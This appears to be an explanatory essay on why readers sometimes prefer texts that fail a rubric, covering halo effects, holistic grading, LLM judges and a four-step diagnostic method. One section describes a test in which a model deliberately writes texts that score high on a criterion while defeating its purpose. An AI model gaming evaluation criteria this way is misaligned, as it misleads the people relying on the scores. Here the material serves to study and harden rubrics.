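People make many of these mistakes even when they fill in a rubric instead of choosing between texts. The workers who missed factual errors in assertive texts had been asked specifically whether the text was factually incorrect, which is the kind of question found in a rubric.

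Hosking and colleagues also found evidence of a halo effect, in which a general impression affects the score for each criterion. They occasionally showed workers a text the model had written for a different request. Such a text is obviously irrelevant, but it should be no more likely than usual to contain a false statement or contradict itself. The workers reported more of both errors, even though their instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request.

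The halo effect did not distort workers' scores for repetition, refusal and formatting in the same way. A worker can see whether a list repeats an item, and so relies less on a general impression. The criteria most exposed to the effect therefore include factual accuracy, which is also among the criteria raters are most likely to neglect when they simply choose the text they prefer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and training would reduce the effect, but they did not test this.

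If people scored B low on accuracy because its bullets had already annoyed them, the readers who preferred B could be right. A word count isn't affected by a general impression of the text, but it can't show whether the trial enrolled nobody over 65.

### Disliking a rule is not an error

A reader can also know everything relevant about a text, including which rules it breaks, and still prefer it. Suppose someone tells the readers of the trial summaries that the limit was 150 words and that B has 210. Those who had assumed there was no limit may switch to A. Others may still prefer B because they think the caveat is worth 60 extra words, and the rubric doesn't show that they are wrong.

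The two groups value different things, and calling the second group mistaken would just restate the rule it disagrees with. If the web form will cut B off at word 150, the editor has to reject it anyway, but a reader can accept that decision and still think B is the better summary.

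## When is the rubric mistaken?

A rubric is mistaken about two texts if it gives the lower score to the one that serves its purpose better. With the trial summaries, this could happen if the rubric's author left out the caveat or treated a rough word limit as a requirement. Rubrics also fail good texts when they reward including details that a skilled writer would leave out, or when they add up criteria even though the importance of each depends on the others.

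Rubrics written by language models often contain these mistakes. Rubrics written by experts contain them too, though there is less evidence on how often. Some studies don't independently check which text is better.

### Quality that markers can't list in advance

Education researchers were arguing about this long before language models wrote essays. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking university work. In analytic grading, the marker judges the work on each criterion separately and usually combines the results with a formula. In holistic grading, the marker grades the work as a whole, then refers to criteria to explain the grade.

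Sadler argues that grading by separate criteria and grading the work as a whole would give many works different grades even if markers never made a mistake. Markers sometimes find an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. In some cases they can't say why. In others they can name the quality that made the difference, but it isn't on the list of criteria the students received. Markers who count it break an implicit promise to grade only by that list, but if they ignore it, they give a grade they believe is wrong.

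Sadler thinks longer lists of criteria don't solve the problem. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while an earlier collection of Sadler's had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some qualities may be impossible to put into words, so that markers learn to recognise them only through experience.

Sadler suggests a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. Someone tries to find or write an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The list passes if they can do neither. The rubric for the trial summaries would probably fail, because a dull summary can easily meet every item.

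These observations come from Sadler's conversations with academics, but Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) found much the same in *Mark my words*, for which they recorded twelve lecturers at two English universities thinking aloud while marking two assignments each. Almost all the lecturers arrived at an overall judgement, and none marked separate elements and then combined the marks. Seven mentioned the criteria, mostly after settling on a rough grade, to fix the exact mark or to justify it. Four had no written criteria to hand. One gave a student some credit for discussing "levels of history" while remarking that this was not in the criteria.

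The recordings show how these lecturers mark, but that doesn't mean their overall judgements are correct. Two-thirds of them compared the work with other students' work, so an essay's grade might depend on which others were marked with it. Asking the lecturers to mark two assignments may have encouraged these comparisons. A lecturer who departs from the list may have noticed a real merit or may just have liked the essay.

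### Criteria that change as people read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study of nine people who build products with language models. They wrote checks for the output of a model that had to pick out and describe up to three well-known names or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the output, but they also needed to grade some output to work out their criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this criteria drift.

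Hashtags caused particular trouble because all nine participants had a rule against them but did not all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want the model to list Nike at all, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. Both got the same program, which only looked for the sign, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

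Revising criteria doesn't always improve them. Two participants began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage.

Similarly, an evaluator who reads trial summary B and then adds six points to the rubric for its caveat may be correcting an omission, or may be writing a rubric that B is bound to win. To prevent the second, *RubricBench* had annotators write criteria from the request alone, before seeing any answers. But annotators are then more likely to omit something they would have recognised on reading an answer. A reasonable compromise is to read one set of answers, settle the criteria, and then score a different set.

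### Criteria that depend on one another

Even a complete list of criteria needs a rule for combining them. When evaluators add up points, a text can make up for any weakness with strengths elsewhere. For example, a third trial summary, C, might open by concluding that the drug "may help some patients" but omit how well it worked. If C is short, has no bullets and makes no unsupported claim, it would miss only the three points for stating the main finding. It would score 0.7 under the original rubric, ahead of B's 0.5, although the doctor would learn almost nothing from it.

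Sadler describes two alternatives to addition. A conjunctive rule requires a minimum level on every criterion, so C would fail for omitting the main finding. A disjunctive rule lets a text earn a grade by scoring high enough on just one criterion, which suits a work so original that its flaws hardly matter. Sadler suspects that markers use rules like these intuitively, which would explain some of the differences between their overall grades and the totals.

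Adding up points also ignores interactions between criteria, like the one between a patient's penicillin allergy and the choice of drug. Similarly, omitting the caveat about patients over 65 is a minor gap in a summary that only reports the trial's figures, but a serious fault in one that recommends the drug for all adults. Six criteria form 15 pairs and over 40 larger combinations that could interact in this way. Nobody could sensibly assign points to all of them, but a reader who judges the summary as a whole can at least consider the important ones.

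A rubric's point values can also be wrong, even when experts assign them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written rubrics from two AI benchmarks. Ten put more of the score on requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential, so an answer could miss the more essential requirements and still get a good score.

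### Rubrics that reward coverage

In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta reported a case in which rubrics consistently favoured AI text over published human writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, they removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) from each of a set of computer science papers. Language models read the rest of the paper and wrote the missing section at about the original length. LLM judges then compared the new section with the original.

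Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges. They showed each pair of versions in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. When simply asked which version was better, the judges preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge.

The researchers then had GPT-5.6 draft instructions for writing a separate rubric for each missing section. Under these rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time. No human readers took part in either test, so the results show a conflict between LLM judges and the researchers' belief that the published sections were better.

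Li and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what the rubrics counted. Under the original instructions, criteria had to name the specific claims, methods and results a strong section must convey. The resulting checklists were long, and a section could score well by restating material from all over the paper, which the researchers call writing a "mini-paper". Human authors often left out such details deliberately because they belonged elsewhere, and lost points for it. A conclusion that drew one lesson from the experiments could score lower than one that also listed the datasets.

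The scoring formula penalised sections that missed the target length, so the models didn't win just by writing more. In earlier tests without a set length, they wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores further.

These rubrics separated the texts clearly, but apparently gave the worse ones higher scores. The rubrics in JudgmentBench failed differently, because texts of different quality mostly earned the same points.

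### Revising the instructions until the expert text won

Li and colleagues next revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using a simple measure of success:

gap = average score of the expert sections − average score of the model's sections

A negative gap means the model-written sections scored higher than the expert ones. One language model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the competing sections, turned the instructions into rubrics and scored both versions from 0 to 10. Another, Kimi K2.6, then received the gap and a list of the examples, starting with those where the expert section had done worst. The list included the names and weights of the criteria and a one-line reason for each score, but not the sections themselves. Kimi rewrote the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and the cycle repeated.

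The researchers ran seven rounds with sections from eight papers and checked the results on five others, which Kimi never saw. On those five, the gap (the expert sections' average score minus the model's) started at −4.2, rose above zero in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The expert sections' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, which gives a gap of 2.3, slightly below the peak. About three-quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections.

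The best version of the instructions gives 35% to 40% of the weight to staying within the section's scope. It tells the rubric writer to treat leaving out details that belong elsewhere as a strength, not as a reason to deduct points. For instance, a related-work section must not mention the paper's own method.

Some of the new rules look like rules of thumb turned into requirements. Under one of them, an abstract should contain no exact numerical results "beyond broad gains", and a single violation should cap the score on a criterion at 5 out of 10. But many good abstracts give an exact result because readers look for it there. An abstract for a drug trial would lose points for reporting the death rate in each group, even though doctors need that result most.

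### Was the expert text really better?

The revision works as intended only if the expert sections are better than the models' sections. Li and colleagues assumed they were and did not have blind readers compare the two. They did run a blind comparison after using the rubrics in training, but it was between sections by two models. If readers would have preferred the model's section to the expert's in some pairs, the revision made the rubrics worse at judging those pairs.

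The assumption is plausible, since the original authors knew their work and had presumably revised it with care. However, a language model, Muse Spark, selected the examples of expert writing. The researchers had it rate the writing in 400 papers and used the 13 highest-rated for this test.

A further test partly supports the revised rubrics. Human sections led GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the source paper's writing was graded high quality, 0.95 when it was graded medium and 0.37 when it was graded low. A rubric that measures quality should produce this order. But the grades apparently came from a language model too, and even sections from the low-quality human papers beat GPT-5.6's. Those sections may have been better, or the rubrics may partly reward habits that are common in human papers.

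Expert readers don't always prefer human literary prose to AI-generated prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), they preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with AI text produced by prompting alone. After the researchers trained the AI further on high-quality books, the experts preferred its writing 62.2% of the time. Treating human text as the standard would therefore have matched most of the experts' preferences before this training but not after it.

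### What happens when people use a poor rubric

People in the *RubricBench* experiment matched existing human preferences less often with generated rubrics (61.0%) than with human-written ones (92.0%). The same evaluators used both kinds of rubric, so their general ability can't explain the difference.

No human raters judged the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the generated rubrics made people's choices worse or just failed to help. LLM judges were tested without one, on the full benchmark of 1,147 pairs. DeepSeek V3.2 matched the human preferences 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with rubrics it had generated, and 84.9% with rubrics written by people.

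A poor rubric was therefore better than none for this judge, but the benchmark's design probably increased the benefit. Its makers looked for difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. A judge that favors these features can easily do worse than chance, and almost any checklist might reduce their influence.

A generated rubric can reverse the right verdict. In one example, a user asked what 120,000 would come to in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The generated one checked for a calculation, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed the one that asked.

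Another user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the form used by MongoDB, a different kind of database. That isn't realistic, and the human-written rubric required the answer to say so. The generated rubric was written as if complete conversion were possible, and it required a software library that the user hadn't mentioned. It failed an honest answer that covered a limited set of queries and passed one that falsely claimed to handle them all.

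Mistakes like these seem to be common. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered only 26% to 54% of those people had written, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of the unmatched ones may still have been sensible, because people also overlook things. In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 classed 13.7% of model-written criteria as strict but of little importance to the request, compared with 8.4% of human-written ones.

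More criteria help if they are the right ones. Giving Gemini 3 Flash eight human-written criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%. But generating more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it drew on 32 generated rubrics instead of four.

### What a Korean essay rubric rewards

A rubric can also favour one group of texts mainly for qualities that are easy to score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines how this happened with Korean argumentative essays. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six essays by school students and 24 by four language models, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44.

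The table shows the criteria that widened the gap most and the three that noticeably narrowed it. Register means a level of formality suited to the type of essay.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
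| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register together account for 44.7% of the gap. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling, so that criterion couldn't distinguish a good AI essay from a weak one. Half of the rubric's points were for expression, which includes spelling and register, compared with 10 of 45 points in the Korean government framework the readers adapted it from.

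Even so, these weights explain only part of the result. Without spelling and register, the AI essays would still lead by 10.16 points out of 85. Creative content would have to be worth about 70 points instead of 10 for the two groups to have equal scores.

The readers also disagreed in their scores for the qualities on which the students did better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of their average scores was 0.821 for the total, but 0.405 for creative content and 0.231 for natural phrasing. One reader rated every model's phrasing above the students', and another rated every model's below. A rubric's author can make scores more consistent by giving more points to spelling, but that leaves fewer points for qualities that may matter more to a reader.

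Park and Han didn't ask which essays anyone preferred, so their results don't show that the wrong ones scored higher on the rubric. The rubric was also made for the study, and nobody had validated it. The readers had helped write it after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. The study had only two student essays from each school level, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

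### The case for rubrics

Park and Han could explain the gap only because the readers had scored each criterion separately. If the readers had simply voted for the AI essays, nobody would know how much spelling had counted. Anyone who thinks it counted too much can recalculate the totals with different weights, without asking the readers to rescore the essays. Li and colleagues likewise examined the rubrics' criteria and found that they rewarded mini-papers.

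This record is less useful if markers decide on a grade first and fill in the criteria afterwards, as the lecturers in the study by Bloxham and colleagues tended to do. The scores then show how a marker justified the grade, which may differ from how the marker reached it. Rules checked by code don't have this weakness, because anyone can run the program again.

Rubrics also give writers fair notice of how their work will be judged. Sadler lists the usual reasons for giving students the criteria in advance: they know what the task requires, they all face the same standard, and they can see how their grade was decided. Likewise, a person who sets a 150-word limit can expect the text to be judged against it.

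Some faults are also easier to find with a rubric. A program can easily count words, which is hard for a reader, and five of the nine participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* said they couldn't assess some criteria as well as an automatic check could. A criterion about whether each claim is true at least prompts someone to look the claims up, which a reader choosing a favourite may never do. That person can still get the answer wrong, since confident prose misled people who had been asked specifically about errors.

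Even imperfect rubrics can detect a bad answer. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), researchers changed answers so that they failed an expert's rubric. The changed answers also failed 40% to 65% of the criteria they had previously passed on model-written rubrics. The model-written rubrics followed the experts' less closely when the answers improved. They may be more useful for rejecting poor texts than for choosing between good ones, although the experiment did not compare them with readers' preferences.

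Holistic judgement has well-documented problems of its own. Sadler notes that markers get tired and bored, become stricter or more lenient as they go, and can be too hard on an average essay that follows several excellent ones. These problems remain whether markers judge one criterion at a time or ignore the criteria.

Sadler also acknowledges that in some fields simple formulas have predicted outcomes at least as well as experts, sometimes with equal or random weights. Sadler doubts that this applies to essays, because they have no measurable inputs and no later outcome to check the formula against. The objection is weaker for a text with a practical use. Researchers could test whether doctors who read a trial summary then choose the right treatment, and whether the rubric or the readers' preference predicts this better.

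Most of the evidence against rubrics concerns particular rubrics, which people can replace or improve. In *RubricBench*, the same evaluators did much better when they had better criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of experts' rubrics. But it also cites essay-scoring research in which rubrics revised using human-scored answers did as well as detailed human-written ones.

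Sadler's objection applies even to the best of these rubrics, because no list includes every quality a reader might value. The objection matters most when both texts meet the essential criteria, as A and B do by correctly reporting the trial's main finding. It does not justify accepting a summary that gets the finding wrong.

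## How can one find out why a preferred text failed?

When readers prefer a text that scored badly, four checks can narrow down the cause. The evaluator first confirms that the text broke the rule, then repeats the comparison with new raters, then corrects only the violation and compares again, and finally lets raters check the facts or see the rule. This order saves effort because rerunning a word counter takes a second, while the later checks need new texts and new raters. With hundreds of pairs, a regression can also estimate how much each criterion matters to raters.

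In the drug-trial example, 70 of 100 readers preferred summary B to summary A. B had 210 words instead of 150 and used the forbidden bullets, but it included a caveat that A left out.

### Step 1: Confirm the failure

When a program checks a rule, the evaluator should run it on exactly the text that readers saw and look at what it counted. If B has eight bullets and the program counted each bullet's hyphen as a word, B's true length is 202 words, which is still far over the limit, so the failure stands. If the program had counted 154 words, the same error would have wrongly failed a text of 146.

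Judged criteria take more work to check. Suppose an LLM judge had also failed B on "Opens with the conclusion". People should grade B on that criterion themselves before seeing the judge's verdict, since graders tend to move towards a grade they already know, according to *SoK*. *SoK* also recommends that the judge quote a passage to support each verdict. A program can then confirm that the passage exists, but not that it meets the criterion.

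LLM judges make enough mistakes to justify this effort. In *RubricEval* (2026), a test of 3,486 verdicts on single criteria, the older model GPT-4o was right on only 56% of the harder cases. Adding more LLM judges may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a cheaper kind of automatic judge had made with high confidence. Three LLM judges repeated these errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. One possible reason is that the wording of a criterion leads every judge to the same answer, even where the human label differs.

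### Testing whether an LLM judge responds to the text

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that a language model judge's verdicts may depend surprisingly little on the text. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge medical answers against criteria written by clinicians, then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the criteria alone. The classifier did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

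Few answers give an exact drug dose and most are polite, so the wording of a criterion can be a fair guide to whether an answer will meet it. A judge whose verdicts follow the wording therefore isn't necessarily at fault. To rule out this explanation, Bagaria and colleagues changed the answers and the criteria separately. Another model wrote 493 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair meant to meet the criterion and the other meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. When the answer stayed the same and the criterion was replaced with its opposite, the verdict reversed for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

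Some of these failures may come from the test materials. A small model also wrote the answers and the reversed criteria, and the researchers' manual checks may have missed some bad ones. Reversing a criterion doesn't always change the correct verdict. If "recommends a diuretic" becomes "recommends against a diuretic", an answer that never mentions diuretics fails both. Larger and newer judges may do much better.

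The test is easy to copy, however. B opens with its conclusion, so an evaluator can make a second version that ends with it. The judge should pass B and fail the second version on the criterion of opening with the conclusion. If it gives both the same verdict, one verdict is wrong, and the judge may not be responding to the text.

### How the presentation of a rubric changes the verdict

A wrong verdict may also come from how the evaluator presents the rubric. For *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (May 2026) gave LLM judges edited rubrics and compared their scores with those of people who had used the originals. The table shows how well the two sets of scores agreed on the order of the texts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. In the last column, the separate requests also included examples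 of scored texts and background information.

| Judge and task | All criteria in one request | One request per criterion | Separate requests with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1, following instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o, word choice in essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1, word choice in essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |

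Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate request made the biggest difference for instruction following. When the judges received all the questions at once, they answered "yes" far too often. Examples and context helped GPT-4o score word choice but made Llama's scores agree less with people's. An evaluator therefore has to test such changes on the particular judge and task.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) seem to give the opposite advice in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. In their tests for the research organisation RAND, LLM judges graded more accurately with a single overall rubric than with one split into separate criteria. But the researchers measured the accuracy of the final grade. Someone who wants to know why B failed needs a verdict on each criterion, even if one overall judgement would give a more accurate grade.

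### Step 2: Repeat the preference

Once the failure is confirmed, new raters should compare the same summaries, with B on the left for half of them and on the right for the rest. If an LLM judge made the original choice, the new raters should be people.

Suppose 38 of 50 readers choose B when it is on the left (76%) and 32 of 50 when it is on the right (64%). B's average is again 70%, and the difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. If B won 76% on the left and 24% on the right, readers would just be favouring the left-hand text. When 70 of 100 readers choose B, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%.

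Raters should also say how strongly they prefer their choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who called an answer "slightly better" changed their minds so often that the researchers excluded those choices from later model tests. If most raters who chose B consider it only slightly better, their preference may need little explanation.

Asking raters why they preferred a text is less useful than it sounds, because people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. Doing so may change what they look for, so it is safer to use a separate group.

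### Step 3: Edit only the violation

If both results hold up, the evaluator can test whether the broken rules affected readers' preference for B. The evaluator can turn B's bullets into ordinary sentences, keeping the same words, so that the new version breaks only the length limit. If readers split evenly between B and this version, the bullets neither helped nor hurt. If they prefer the new version, readers chose B over A despite its bullets.

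Length is harder to isolate because nobody can cut 60 words and leave everything else the same. One solution is to make two edits:

- Cut B to 150 words, but keep the caveat and every other fact.
- Pad A to 210 words with repetition.

If the short B still beats A, the original B's extra length can't explain its win, and the caveat is a more likely reason. If the padded A beats the original A, readers are rewarding length itself. Both can happen. If a short B without bullets still wins, it is also a practical solution, since it satisfies the readers and the rubric.

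*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports comparisons of this kind for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three raters per pair. The raters chose the more flattering answer about half the time, whereas LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features, automatic judges disagreed with the majority of raters in 39.4% of comparisons, so they are a poor substitute for people at this step.

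Some of the edits changed more than they were supposed to. In one edit meant to add length, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that recommends 30 minutes of jogging or cycling and mentions cortisol. The new sentence is also more informative and more technical, so someone who prefers it may not care about its length.

### Correcting for accidental changes

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a partial solution. They noticed that a language model asked to change one feature of a text often improves others too. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. A reward model gave one original −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6. Beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

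Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature, and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the feature = score after two rewrites − score after one rewrite

The second rewrite again began with a vowel but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. For B, a model would turn the bullets into sentences and then back into bullets, and readers would compare the two rewrites, not the original B.

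The method works if the accidental changes are similar in both directions and their effects simply add to the feature's effect. Reber and colleagues tested it on reward models, but Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to prepare their texts for human raters.

As another safeguard, *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of the edit with that of a harmless change in wording. If paraphrasing B with its bullets intact changes as many votes as removing the bullets, there is no good reason to think the bullets matter.

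### Step 4: Show raters the facts or the rule

Readers may prefer B because they don't know about the word limit, or because they believe a false caveat. To find out which, the evaluator can have three groups vote twice. Before the second vote, one group sees the full request, another checks the caveat against the trial report, and the third gets no new information. The third group is necessary because people sometimes change their minds even without new information, as they did in about a third of the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

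Suppose each group has 100 readers, of whom 70 choose B at first. The second votes might look like this.

| New information | Votes for B before | Votes for B after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 |
| The full request, with its limits | 70 | 61 |
| The trial report | 70 | 25 |

With these results, the rule matters to a few readers, but the main problem is that the caveat is wrong. If the last figure were 72, the caveat would probably be right and most readers would still want B. The evaluator should ask all three groups which summary they would rather receive. Asking which one follows the request would push the second group towards A, regardless of which they wanted.

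Some faults become clear only when people use a text. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after raters see a simulated outcome, such as whether a product the chatbot recommended meets the buyer's needs. Similarly, doctors could use one of the summaries to choose a treatment for a 70-year-old patient, learn whether the trial supports their choice, and then say which summary they prefer. This works only if the simulated outcome is realistic.

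### Explaining many pairs at once

With many pairs, evaluators can use logistic regression to estimate how differences on each criterion relate to raters' choices. The method resembles style control, but its terms are the criteria in the rubric:

log-odds that X beats Y = b₁ × (difference on criterion 1) + b₂ × (difference on criterion 2) + …

Each difference is X's score minus Y's. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of X's chance of winning to its chance of losing, so 0 means X has a 50% chance of winning. Software finds the coefficients, b₁, b₂ and so on, that best fit the votes.

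For illustration, suppose 100 extra words add 0.6 to the log-odds and a banned format subtracts 0.3. A text with both has log-odds of 0.3, and its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

A longer text that uses the banned format wins about 57% of the time against an otherwise similar text. Without the banned format it would win about 65% of the time, so raters do penalise the format, but by less than they reward the extra length.

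B's 60 extra words add 0.36 and its bullets subtract 0.3, for a total of 0.06, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.5%. Since 70% of readers chose B, length and bullets explain very little of its lead, and the evaluator should look for other differences, such as the caveat.

### Why the coefficients are not causal

The regression's coefficients show which features tend to accompany a win, but not what would happen if a writer changed one of them. As with style control, the coefficient for length can include the effect of something the regression leaves out, such as the caveat. The halo effect can also reverse cause and effect, with raters scoring a text as clearer because they prefer it.

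*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether the features that predicted a scoring gap also caused it, though with LLM judges rather than human raters. Length and style best predicted how far two judges' scores for the same text differed. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual differences and cut them to about 69% of their length. In another version, they removed hedging and emphasis. Neither edit measurably changed the gap between the judges, and the results rule out effects larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. Length and style helped identify the unusual texts without causing the difference.

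Existing preference data can understate or overstate a feature's effect. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues analysed, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. When they isolated each feature, its link with human preference became stronger for lists and weaker for jargon. This may be partly because a feature stands out more when little else differs. A large coefficient is therefore a good reason to test an edit, but the test gives better evidence of the cause.

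### Testing the rubric itself

If a rubric conflicts with preferences in many pairs, the whole rubric may need testing. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for testing general rubrics that evaluators reuse across many requests. The method tests both the wording of the rubrics and the scores that LLM judges produce with them.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Structure | Each criterion covers one thing, doesn't contradict itself and is concrete enough to apply |
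| Reliability | Scores stay similar across different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criterion |
| Preference fit | The criteria apply to the requests and help a judge to predict people's choices |
| Resistance to exploitation | A text can't easily score high while defeating a criterion's purpose |

The test for exploitation uses three language models. The first writes texts designed to score high while violating the intent of a criterion. The second scores them from 0 to 10, and the third, which doesn't see the scores, checks whether the texts that scored at least 7 really are exploitative. For the criterion "Opens with the conclusion", such a text might begin with "The trial reached an important conclusion" but never include the conclusion itself.

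Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing rubrics, and none did best on every test. The rubrics that were hardest to exploit also gave the most stable results when the same judge repeated a comparison. But different judges often disagreed when using them, and on average only 3% of the criteria in these rubrics applied to a given request.

Roy and colleagues then tried two repairs on their rubrics. The first kept only the criteria on which the texts people preferred usually scored higher, which raised the accuracy with which LLM judges predicted human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrote criteria using examples of texts that had fooled the judge, for instance by capping the score or stating what not to reward. The share of exploitative attempts that got high scores fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges changed little.

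Different versions of the rubric produced the two gains. The more accurate version still gave high scores to 43.2% of exploitative attempts, and the version that was harder to exploit predicted only 64.9% of preferences. The exploitation figures are also approximate because language models carried out the whole test. People who checked a sample confirmed 72.7% of the texts that the third model had labeled exploitative.

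Selecting criteria by preference also assumes that the raters are right. Roy and colleagues give the example of brevity, which may distinguish many pairs even though raters prefer the shorter text in only about half of them. Selecting by preference could therefore remove brevity as a criterion, which would be a mistake if the summary had to fit a web form with a 150-word limit. For this reason, Roy and colleagues exclude from the method's scope any rules that should override preferences.

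### From the finding to the remedy

The table lists the likely fault for each finding and what to do about it.

| Finding | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program counted hyphens as words | The code check | Correct the program and rescore every text |
| People agree that the LLM judge's verdict is wrong | The judge, or how the evaluator presented the criterion | Use one request per criterion, try examples, and test the judge on texts that clearly pass or fail |
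| People disagree about whether the text meets the criterion | A vague criterion | Rewrite it with examples, or remove it |
| B's lead disappears with new raters | Noise in the first vote | Treat the pair as undecided or collect more votes |
| B wins only when it is on the left | The order of the texts | Show both orders equally often |
| A padded with repetition beats the original A | Raters reward length | Compare versions of equal length |
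| B still wins after edits make it follow the rules | The rubric probably omits something readers value | Use the edited text, and consider a new criterion |
| Readers abandon B after checking its facts | Raters missed an error | Give raters the source, or have an expert check the facts |
| Readers abandon B after seeing the request | The comparison hid the rule | Show raters the full request |
| Readers know the facts and the rule and still prefer B | A real conflict between the rule and readers' preferences | Ask the requester whether the rule is a hard requirement |
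| Across many pairs, texts that meet a criterion tend to lose | Raters may dislike what it rewards, or something that accompanies it | Test a single edit before changing the rubric |
| Texts score high while defeating a criterion's purpose | A loophole in the criterion | Add a cap or an exclusion, then test it again |

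## How should the two results be combined when evaluating text?

Evaluators choosing between texts should usually reject any that fail a hard requirement, use readers' preferences to choose among the rest, and report the scores on the other criteria alongside. They first have to separate hard requirements, such as a web form's length limit, from softer criteria, such as an editor's dislike of bullets, because a plain list doesn't distinguish between them. If the requester would accept less of one quality to get more of another, a weighted sum is reasonable, but the choice of weights may determine which text wins.

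### Sorting the criteria

Evaluators can identify a hard requirement by asking the requester whether they would reject an otherwise excellent text for breaking it. For example, if an editor would accept 160 words to get a caveat about patients over 65, the 150-word limit is a soft criterion.

Other rules, such as British spelling or a ban on bullet points, belong to a publisher's house style. They mainly keep many texts consistent with each other, which a reader comparing two summaries can't see. An editor or a program can often correct such faults in a minute, so they are a poor reason to reject the better draft. These faults matter more if nobody will edit the text before publication.

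| Kind of rule | Example | Who decides | What readers' preferences can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requirement | At most 150 words, because the web form cuts off the rest | The requester, or whoever controls the form | Nothing about whether the rule applies |
| Soft criterion | Opens with the conclusion | The requester decides whose needs count | How much it matters to those readers |
| House style | No bullets | The publisher | Whether the convention puts readers off |

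The requester's authority has limits. An editor can decide how long a summary may be, but can't make a false statement about a drug acceptable, because patients bear the risk.

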